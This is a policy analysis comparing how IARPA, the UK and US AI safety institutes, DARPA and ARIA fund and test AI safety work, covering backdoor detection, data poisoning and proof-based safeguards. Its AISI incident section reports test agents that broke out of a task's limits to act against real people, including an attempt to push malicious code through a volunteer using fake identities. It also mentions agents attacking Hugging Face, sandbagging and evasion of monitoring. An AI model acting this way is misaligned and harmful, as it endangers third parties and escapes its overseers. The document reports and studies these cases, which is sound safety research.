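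Clayton's new position could help IARPA with its biggest practical difficulty, getting access to closed models. He told CNBC that the Force had set out how it would ensure that AI companies kept the commitments they made at the White House in September, and that it would keep talking to them. Companies may respond faster to a request for access if it comes from his office. But his position also creates a conflict of interest. If IARPA's evaluators found a serious flaw in a company's model, publishing it could upset a relationship that their boss was responsible for maintaining.

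Clayton may also have to rely on the companies' goodwill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, written before his appointment to the Force, states that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. It would also limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. If the bill became law in that form, Clayton would be leading domestic AI policy from an office that Congress meant to confine to foreign threats.

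Other departments can fill some of the gaps. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force that will work with Clayton against fraudsters, criminal groups and foreign governments that try to compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It targets people who misuse or attack AI systems. But Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's main civilian body for cyber defence, was missing from the Force. Hospitals and power companies that already deal with that agency would be among the first to need any warning from IARPA's research.

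## How AI safety institutes differ from IARPA

IARPA pays outside teams to invent methods, tests those methods for a few years and then ends the program. An AI safety institute is a government body whose own scientists test companies' AI models as they appear. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both examine models from leading developers before release.

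### Two institutes with unequal means

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to AISI's *About*, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its researchers study misuse (such as help with cyberattacks), alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to supervise a system that may not). They had examined more than 30 advanced systems in the two years before AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

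AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, so it gets early access only when developers agree. AISI's *Blog* lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISI is part of NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025 and promised that "censorship and regulations" would no longer limit innovators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Trump later ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for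 Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its published assessments use the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's duties. The center runs unclassified tests for abilities that could threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list does not include AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, though AISI studies them. CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and when NIST (2026) presented the center's work in March, it listed supporting the spread of AI through the US economy first. Because CAISI promotes American AI, it has a reason to hope its tests find nothing alarming.

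CAISI must also look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises a similar concern, that foreign governments could poison the data behind American technology. Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models but not their training data, so checking these models for backdoors is close to the problem TrojAI worked on. If TrojAI's detectors can be made to work on large models, CAISI would be their obvious civilian user.

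CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación from November 2026. By Matheny's 2017 figures, $10 million would pay for one typical unclassified IARPA program. CAISI has to use it to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and foreign models, and to help with industry standards.

CAISI's access to frontier models is better than its funding. In May 2026, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running on updated terms. Developers may supply versions of their models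 with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). That lets testers see what an attacker could do with a model after getting past its safeguards.

| | IARPA | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the problem | A program manager, with agencies that want the result | The institute | The center, under directions from the commerce secretary |
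| Who tests | Evaluators separate from the research teams | Its own staff | Its own staff, with other agencies |
| Access | In TrojAI, models the evaluators built | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Unreleased models, if developers agree |
| Duration | A few years per program | No fixed end | No fixed end |
| Publication | Mostly open research, secret use | Frequent, but the institute chooses what to publish | Had stopped by August 2026 |
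| Power to compel | None over developers; it can stop paying its own teams | None | None |

### One simulated attack for every model

AISI's permanent staff can do work that an IARPA program can't, such as its cyber tests. Its researchers built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and they estimate that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. An AI agent works through the network by itself and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write.

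Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its results within two weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The May results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

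| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the increase from three to six could be luck. Results from a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, make real progress more likely. The April version had failed to finish it, and the newer one finished it three times in ten.

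The simulated networks had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI runs successive models on the same tasks so it can plot a trend, whereas TrojAI's evaluators changed the difficulty between rounds. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. A government needs this information to decide how quickly to strengthen its own networks, and an IARPA program wouldn't have been set up to supply it.

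Nobody in the study invented a defence. A better score on The Last Ones means that a company has built a more dangerous model, whereas TrojAI scored teams on how well their detectors worked. AISI also expects its undefended networks to become too easy to show differences between the best models, so it has to build harder ones to keep measuring them.

An IARPA-style program could use the same network to improve defences. Several teams would each supply a system for spotting intruders, and evaluators would run the same attacking agent against every system. The evaluators would score each system on the share of attacks it stopped and how often it interrupted legitimate work. AISI's staff could supply the attacker and the network.

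### Nineteen actions outside the test

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare one of its simulated networks with a new one. The agents could use the open internet because they needed to download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

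AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being careful.

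| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so the results do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of its runs. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also had mixed evidence on whether the agents realised they were acting in the real world. Some agents' instructions wrongly led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution, as with the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test that month. Others had everything they needed to solve the task properly but broke out of its limits anyway.

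If the testers had recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge, they would have had no reason to list these actions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, will miss a serious mistake along the way. AISI used software to scan the records of all 122 runs and had experts read them as well.

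In March, AISI had tried to anticipate trouble by publishing a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run them. None of the July agents tried to break out, because the testers had given them internet access. If a program manager had written "prevent sandbox escape" into a call for proposals in 2025, the program could have produced excellent scores and the same incident could still have happened.

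An institute's clearest advantage is that its staff can pursue a failure they weren't looking for, while a scored program looks for the failure its managers chose. AISI's staff found a failure while doing something else and were free to change their plans. By 28 September they had published a new evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October they published an account of their new security measures and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

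The incident also shows why someone should check the testers' own work. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. Its monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards. AISI investigated and reported on its own mistake, though it said it intended to have METR conduct a review.

### Grants without a common test

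AISI also pays outside researchers, mainly through the Alignment Project. It launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners include Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

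More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. AISI judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and usefulness, and on the team's ability, and invited 101 teams to submit a full application. Its staff helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The first and least expensive stage eliminated about 87 percent of applicants, and 59 percent of the teams that passed it received funding. If the process rejected any unusually good ideas, it probably rejected most of them then.

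The awards averaged about £450,000. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, they ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund can also offer computing and advice from AISI's researchers. The whole fund is roughly $35 million, about what a typical unclassified IARPA program would spend in three and a half years by Matheny's figures. IARPA would divide that money among a handful of teams working on one problem.

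Three of the projects show why no leaderboard could rank the 60:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One strand asks how what a system remembers or forgets could shape its behaviour.
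- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford University, are testing a training method designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

The Stanford project comes closest to having a score, because the researchers can compare their theory's predictions with the resulting models. The economists might produce something valuable that no test would detect for years. AISI's method suits work like this, but it depends heavily on the reviewers. Bengio, for instance, also sits on AISI's advisory board. Overlaps like this are hard to avoid in a small field, and they matter more when reviewers choose the winners than when winners are determined by a hidden test.

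The institute has no end date, but the fund has been less dependable than that might suggest. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A university can't hire researchers on that basis. An IARPA team can lose its money at any review, but it knows when the next review is and what score it has to beat.

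CAISI's published duties don't include making grants, and its annual budget is less than a third of what the Alignment Project awarded. A US researcher with an idea for a new way to find backdoors would have to seek funding from another part of the government.

### NIST's new hidden tests

NIST has kept one part of the TrojAI arrangement, testing models on data that their developers have never seen, in a program separate from CAISI. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched this program, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), everyone gets the same data, metrics and scoring, and the sealed environment reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test data.

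The first three tasks require models that handle both pictures and text to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST plans to add more tasks. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, and developers learn how their models compare with others.

Unlike TrojAI, AITE isn't part of a program with a closing date. But its initial tasks measure whether models are useful, and a model that analyses every image correctly could still contain a trojan. Participation is also voluntary, and TrojAI attracted few outside teams when it offered them a leaderboard and no money. AITE may do better because companies can advertise a good result from a government laboratory, but companies that expect a bad one can choose not to take part.

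NIST could use what it learned from running TrojAI's server to add a safety task, such as asking entrants to find trojans in newly built models. It would need money for the models as well as for a server.

AISI withholds data too. It tests models on two private sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and reports in a summary of its main findings that the best models now far surpass researchers with PhDs in biology. Hiding the evaluator from an agent is harder. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

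### When access depends on consent

TrojAI's evaluators made their own models, so they didn't need a developer's permission. The institutes examine commercial models, on terms that the developer accepts.

If developers refused to give safety institutes access to closed models and they had to rely on models they could download, they would learn about the best models' dangerous abilities roughly half a year late. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Half a year is a long delay when the length of task models can complete may double in under five months. The loss would be greater for questions about a particular model, such as whether its safeguards hold or whether it has picked up an unwanted aim, because an institute can't answer them by testing another company's open model.

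A tester that relies on companies' goodwill for access also has a reason to be gentle with them. So far, AISI has been willing to embarrass the companies that give it access. It named models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its incident report, although both companies contribute to the Alignment Project, and it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra in the same month that OpenAI began releasing the model. These publications are better evidence of independence than a promise would be, but outsiders can't know what AISI left out.

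The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Neither AI institute can set a binding standard or keep an unsafe model off the market. An executive order from June 2026 moved the US government slightly closer to that role for models' cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA sets a classified threshold and decides which models cross it. Developers who volunteer to take part are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to selected partners. That is enough time to run an existing test, but too little to develop a new one.

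The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the same agency writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It wants government-funded research centres to check the assessments, and suggests Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which worked on TrojAI's tests, as one of them. Outside checking is harder when the rules are secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August and had not released it by 10 September.

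### The pull of the next release

Developers decide when an AI safety institute gets new models to test. Evaluators in IARPA's TrojAI program could take 14 months to prepare their first language-model round, but an institute's report on a new model's dangers is most useful before the model's public release. The institute also often needs the scientists who are best able to invent new methods to work on the next test.

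Testing is also taking more computing. AISI's older cyber exercises gave each attempt up to 2.5 million tokens, while its harder ones allow 50 million and The Last Ones allows 100 million. Testing one model ten times on that network can use a billion tokens, and AISI expects that even larger token budgets would reveal more ability. Staff then have to work out what the agents did. AISI has released a tool that stops tests once the results are precise enough, which should help, but AISI's funding would have to keep growing for its other research to keep its share.

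There is little sign yet that testing has displaced other research. In 2026 AISI also published work on how the wording of a question affects flattery by chatbots, on whether AI systems will become harder to supervise, and on attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, its researchers had already tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it can do both testing and research, which would be much harder for an institute with CAISI's budget.

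However, most of this research can be finished in months. IARPA's fixed term protects a team from interruption, even though it can seem limiting compared with a permanent institute. No one could take TrojAI's performers off their work on detectors for three weeks when a company announced a new chatbot.

### A change of government

CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the government planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

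Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, which it needs. The better evidence for the critics is that CAISI has stopped publishing reports. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in June. In July, it worked with AISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

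Pressure of this kind predates the current administration. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a study of weaknesses in AI systems that NIST completed but never published. People familiar with the study told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

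AISI has changed direction less sharply. It replaced "safety" with "security" in its name but continues to research alignment and control. Its leaders could still face the same pressure from a future British government, because AISI is part of a ministry and has no regulatory powers.

IARPA is at least as exposed to politics as CAISI, and its parent office ordered it to move away from long-term research in August 2025. Yet TrojAI's final report came out in January 2026. Its teams had also published their own papers, many of them from universities that didn't need the government's permission to publish. Funding outside researchers makes their work harder to suppress. AISI has some of this protection through its 60 grantees, but CAISI does most of its work with its own staff, so an order to stop publishing can keep nearly all of that work from the public.

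## ARPA-style agencies for AI safety, existing and proposed

The United States and Britain already pay for some AI safety research through ARPA-style agencies. DARPA launched two programs in 2026, CLARA and AI Forge, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run Safeguarded AI since 2024. All three judge research results differently from IARPA. CLARA uses logical proofs as well as scores, and AI Forge sets research questions without pass marks. Safeguarded AI originally aimed to prove that AI systems were safe, but it now mostly uses AI to prove that other software is secure.

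### CLARA: proofs as well as scores

Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) is about AI systems with several parts. In a weapons system, for example, a neural network might recognise vehicles in sensor images while written rules determine whether the crew may fire. One rule could forbid firing at any target too close to a school bus. Software that applies rules can print a proof that its answer follows from the rules and the facts, which a person can check line by line. A neural network can handle a much wider range of inputs but can't produce such a proof.

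According to DARPA's *CLARA*, AI companies usually tack reasoning software onto a machine-learning system, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA's teams must combine the two much more closely, so that the learned parts also produce answers that software can prove.

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by the program's manager, Grosof (2026), cites a 2015 pilot on banking regulation as evidence that rules can work. The pilot was about 1,000 times faster than existing practice and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. But Grosof worked on the pilot himself, and the existing practice was mostly manual. Banking regulation is also close to an ideal subject because its rules are already written down.

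Reasoning about uncertain facts can take an impossible amount of computing. A system needs about 2<sup>600</sup> numbers, more than 10<sup>180</sup>, to describe how likely every combination of 600 true-or-false statements is. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that don't affect one another, it needs only 60 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 61,440. The saving depends on the groups being independent. If a logistics system treats two suppliers as independent and gives each a 10 percent chance of failing this month, it can prove that the chance of losing both is 1 percent. But if both suppliers use the same port, the real chance could be as high as 10 percent, even though the proof is valid.

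CLARA's requirements reflect this limit. Systems must be fully verifiable, make no more errors than the best existing ones, and be more reliable on the whole task. They must combine at least two kinds of AI in the first phase and three in the second. Computing time must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of knowledge in the system. This rules out exponential growth but doesn't guarantee speed. If the time grows with the sixth power, a system with 1,000 facts needs about 10<sup>18</sup> steps.

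A separate validation team checks the results and writes problems for two hackathons, where the research teams try to solve them with one another's tools. This separation is weaker than TrojAI's. The research teams help identify the existing systems they have to beat, so they have a reason to suggest weak ones. The validators work out the test patterns with the research teams in advance, and may also build a reasoning system for those teams to use, in which case they would partly be checking their own work.

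The first phase of DARPA's CLARA program lasts 15 months and the second nine. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* dates the call to 10 February, and DARPA (2026) later set the expected start for 22 June, about 19 weeks after the call. DARPA is using the same type of prototype agreement as IARPA's new AI programs, which suggests these agreements can speed up a program's start if the agency wants them to.

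CLARA has no named customer. Grosof lists logistics, war games, medicine and targeting as possible uses, and expects later projects to find users and build a commercial community. An IARPA manager would have needed interested agencies before starting. DARPA can work on a general method without them, but it may end up with a well-tested software library that nobody adopts.

### AI Forge: fifteen questions for universities

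In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told DARPA to start a program with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI on interpretability, control (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and robustness against attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets five challenges in each area. The challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The program therefore started from what the companies and agencies could agree on, which gave it an early audience but probably favoured problems they already recognised.

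Several of the challenges are close to the failures of the following summer. In one, DARPA asked for sandboxes designed on the assumption that the agent inside can't be trusted. It published the challenge on 1 June, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the same challenge, DARPA acknowledged that checking every action beforehand may be too slow. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each check lasts two seconds, the checks add 33 minutes. If only the riskiest 2 percent need approval, they add 40 seconds, but somebody has to decide which 20 actions are risky. In AISI's incident, agents created accounts and left public messages, and a filter could easily have classed either as harmless.

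Another challenge also concerns backdoors, the subject of TrojAI. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the internet, and warns that very few altered files can create a backdoor. TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models, but AI Forge also calls for training methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence a model. A developer could use such a method without finding the poisoned files, but would have to trust the method's assumptions about the attacker.

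DARPA's report sets no common test for the 15 challenges. It criticises today's fixed benchmarks because they don't predict how agents perform in real use, and because capable agents can learn that they are being tested. Research teams are supposed to develop better tests, in which evaluators change the conditions while the agent is working. An evaluator might cut off an agent's access to a database halfway through a task to find out whether it asks for help or invents the missing figures. It is sensible to fund this work before holding a tournament, but in the meantime DARPA has no score for comparing a team that explains models with one that builds sandboxes.

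Universities will lead the projects, and AI Forge is supposed to give them access to the most advanced models and enough computing power to study them. TrojAI's performers never had access to commercial models. DARPA (2026) gave universities three weeks in June to describe their capabilities and interests. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passed the invitation on to alignment researchers, many of whom don't usually work with the military.

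The agencies have been less specific about governance and money. DARPA describes AI Forge as a forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies. The research-funding tracking company Granted reports that DARPA and NSF govern it jointly and that a non-profit, unnamed at the time, will administer it. Granted also puts projects at $750,000 to $3 million each, but DARPA's report contains no budget to compare this with. Universities that rely on the AI companies for models will have the same reason as the safety institutes to be gentle with them.

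DARPA will revise the challenges every six months, which should help it keep up with new kinds of model better than TrojAI did. But frequent revisions make longer research harder. A one-year project would face at most two revisions, while a five-year doctorate could face ten.

The intended users are defence and intelligence agencies and the AI companies themselves. DARPA's *AI Forge* states the program's hypothesis that early, shared research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Adoption is a reasonable goal for reliability research but a poor measure of success for safety research, because a good test will sometimes lead an agency not to adopt a system.

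### Safeguarded AI: the original plan

ARIA's program began with an objection to testing. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its founding director, argued that an evaluation can reveal a safety problem but gives very little confidence that there isn't one, because users can ask questions the evaluators didn't. Skilled attackers find more problems but can't try everything either. He wanted a guarantee of the form

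for every starting condition *C* in a family *I*, P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*,

where *I* can contain infinitely many conditions. Sampling can't establish this, so Dalrymple turned to proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper he led, describes the three parts of such a guarantee. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

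A controller that keeps an electricity grid at 50 hertz might have the specification that the frequency never deviates by more than 0.2 hertz. In a very simple world model, the controller halves any deviation every second, so a grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of its target will be within 0.1 hertz after one second, 0.05 hertz after two, and so on. This proof covers every starting point in that range and all future time, which no number of test runs could do. But the model leaves out sudden power station failures, so the proof doesn't apply if one pushes the frequency down by a full hertz.

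Dalrymple planned to use advanced AI to build realistic world models, search for proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. The result would be a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. A large neural network can search for the proof without being trusted, because a small, well-tested program checks each step of the finished proof and rejects a bad one.

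He also hoped to persuade governments to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, by showing that gatekeepers worked and made money. In his simplified model of this agreement, the research had to take less than 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Those thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they explain why ARIA wanted demonstrations on power grids and supply chains, where a guarantee could pay for itself.

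### What ARIA changed

ARIA set aside £18 million of the program's £59 million for a non-profit that would develop the machine learning, and offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write their proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would therefore probably appear anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and its chief executive agreed that they should.

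ARIA next dropped a planned round of applications in areas such as energy and logistics and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA announced that Dalrymple would become an adviser and that Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, would direct it. In her revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judged that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would help society withstand attacks instead.

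Stopping the competition was a good use of a program manager's freedom. A committee with a published timetable would probably have finished the selection and paid somebody to develop what AI companies were about to develop themselves. The change of subject had a bigger drawback, because a provably secure firewall limits the damage a hostile AI system can do but doesn't reveal whether a system is hostile. Ammann still hopes to verify systems that contain neural networks, such as controllers for power grids, but cybersecurity comes first and the program is due to end in late 2027.

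The current test is unlike anything in TrojAI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, asks for three to six "blue teams" to build security software and prove that it has certain properties. One independent "red team" tries to break it. They work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds and verifies a component while the red team watches.
2. For one week, the red team attacks every component and records what it did.
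3. In the last week, the blue teams study the attacks and agree a new target with ARIA.

The red team sees the whole design, so a component that survives has passed a harder test than one that relied on secrecy. TrojAI's evaluators, by contrast, mostly used attackers who hadn't adapted to the detectors. ARIA expects to pay the red team £2 million to £3 million, or 10 to 15 percent of the call's funding, compared with about a quarter for testing at IARPA. Because there is only one red team, its habits and blind spots affect the testing of every component, and a second team for the final cycle would be worth the money.

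Each blue team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and has to publish its specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps to use or sell its component within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. ARIA also has contacts among infrastructure operators, who help set realistic requirements. The program therefore has known users, without the secrecy that surrounds IARPA's.

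It has started slowly, though. ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July 2026 and begin work on 1 September. In mid-November, ARIA still said in *Safeguarded AI* that it would announce them in the coming months. It was also accepting more blue teams, in quarterly batches. A team that started in January 2027 would have time for at most five full cycles before the program ended.

### Whether a proof can replace a benchmark

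For a precise property of a small program, a proof is much better than a test. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10<sup>22</sup> years, but a proof can cover every one. A proof also holds whether or not the software can recognise a test, because it doesn't depend on observing the software's behaviour.

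DARPA's HACMS program showed that formal verification could work outside the laboratory. Its formally verified software held up against skilled attackers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But verification was laborious. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI has reduced the labour of proving that code meets its specification. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which general-purpose language models had to write code and prove that it met each specification. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in a second and 27 percent in a third. The models were given the specifications, though, and writing the right specification becomes the harder part as AI gets better at the proofs.

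ARIA argues that an AI system will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of test cases. This is true of the proof itself, but a system rewarded for producing proofs has the same reason to exploit a gap in the specification as a gap in a benchmark. For example, if the specification for a function that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

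A simple bound shows how much depends on the specification and the world model. Let *p* be the proven limit on the chance of harm, and let *q* be the chance that the model or specification is wrong in a way that matters. If it is wrong, harm may be certain. The overall chance of harm is therefore at most

(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*.

If *p* is one in a million and *q* is one in a hundred, the limit is just over 1 percent, about ten thousand times the proven figure. A better proof would barely lower that limit. Only evidence about the model and the specification can reduce *q*, and most of that evidence has to come from tests, attacks and experience.

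ARIA admits these limits, warning in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the real attacker may differ from the imagined one, and that the proof relies on hardware and software nobody has verified. One suggested project would verify the software that decides which devices may join a private network. The proof would assume that the organisation has identified its users correctly, so it would still hold if an employee gave an attacker an account. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, so even perfectly verified code would leave most of the cost in place.

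A funder could apply IARPA's method to the specifications. Evaluators would write a hidden set of faulty programs, such as the sorter that returns nothing, along with some correct ones. Each team would submit a specification, and the evaluators would score it on how many faulty programs it ruled out and how many correct ones it allowed. A high score wouldn't prove that the specification was complete, since the evaluators can include only faults they have thought of. But it would give a funder some way to compare specifications, which are the part of a proof that people have to take on trust.

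People can't yet specify mathematically most of what they want from a large language model. "Never reveal this password" is fairly easy to specify, but "don't mislead the user" is not. Proof is therefore most useful for the software around a model, such as the sandbox that contains it or the program that controls its permissions. Most of the evidence about the model itself will still have to come from benchmarks and investigations.

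### Proposals for new bodies

ARIA began as a proposal for a "UK ARPA". In 2020, Nick Bostrom, Haydn Belfield and Sam Hilton, who worked on catastrophic risks and long-term policy, gave Parliament written evidence on what such an agency should be. Parliament later created ARIA as a general funder with no duty to work on AI safety, and ARIA took up the subject because Dalrymple proposed it. A general agency therefore lets a single manager start a safety program without a new law, but also lets later managers stop funding the subject.

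IFP's proposed office for AI "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour, would focus on one hard technical problem, as ARPA does, but its mock attackers would have access to test leading companies' training directly. That would be a big improvement on TrojAI if the companies agreed. AI Forge now covers part of the problem with its challenge on poisoned data, but it relies on university projects rather than attackers working with the developers.

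The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national center for AI reliability and security, which would build on CAISI. The proposal follows the ARPA model less closely, since the center would be a permanent body with its own experts, much like AISI. It would help most with testing new models quickly and keeping skilled evaluators together. Judging by CAISI's small budget, the government has not yet paid for anything on that scale. The Federation has also called for more research on AI assurance, some of which AI Forge may now provide.

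IFP has separately argued for public funding of independent research organisations. An ARPA program pays a team to solve a problem that its manager has chosen, whereas an independent organisation would get steadier funding and more freedom to choose its own problems. This arrangement would suit work on corrigibility, which has no agreed final test, but it would also make failure harder to recognise and funding harder to stop. NSF has begun to move in this direction with its X-Labs program, which, according to Granted, uses flexible agreements instead of ordinary grants.

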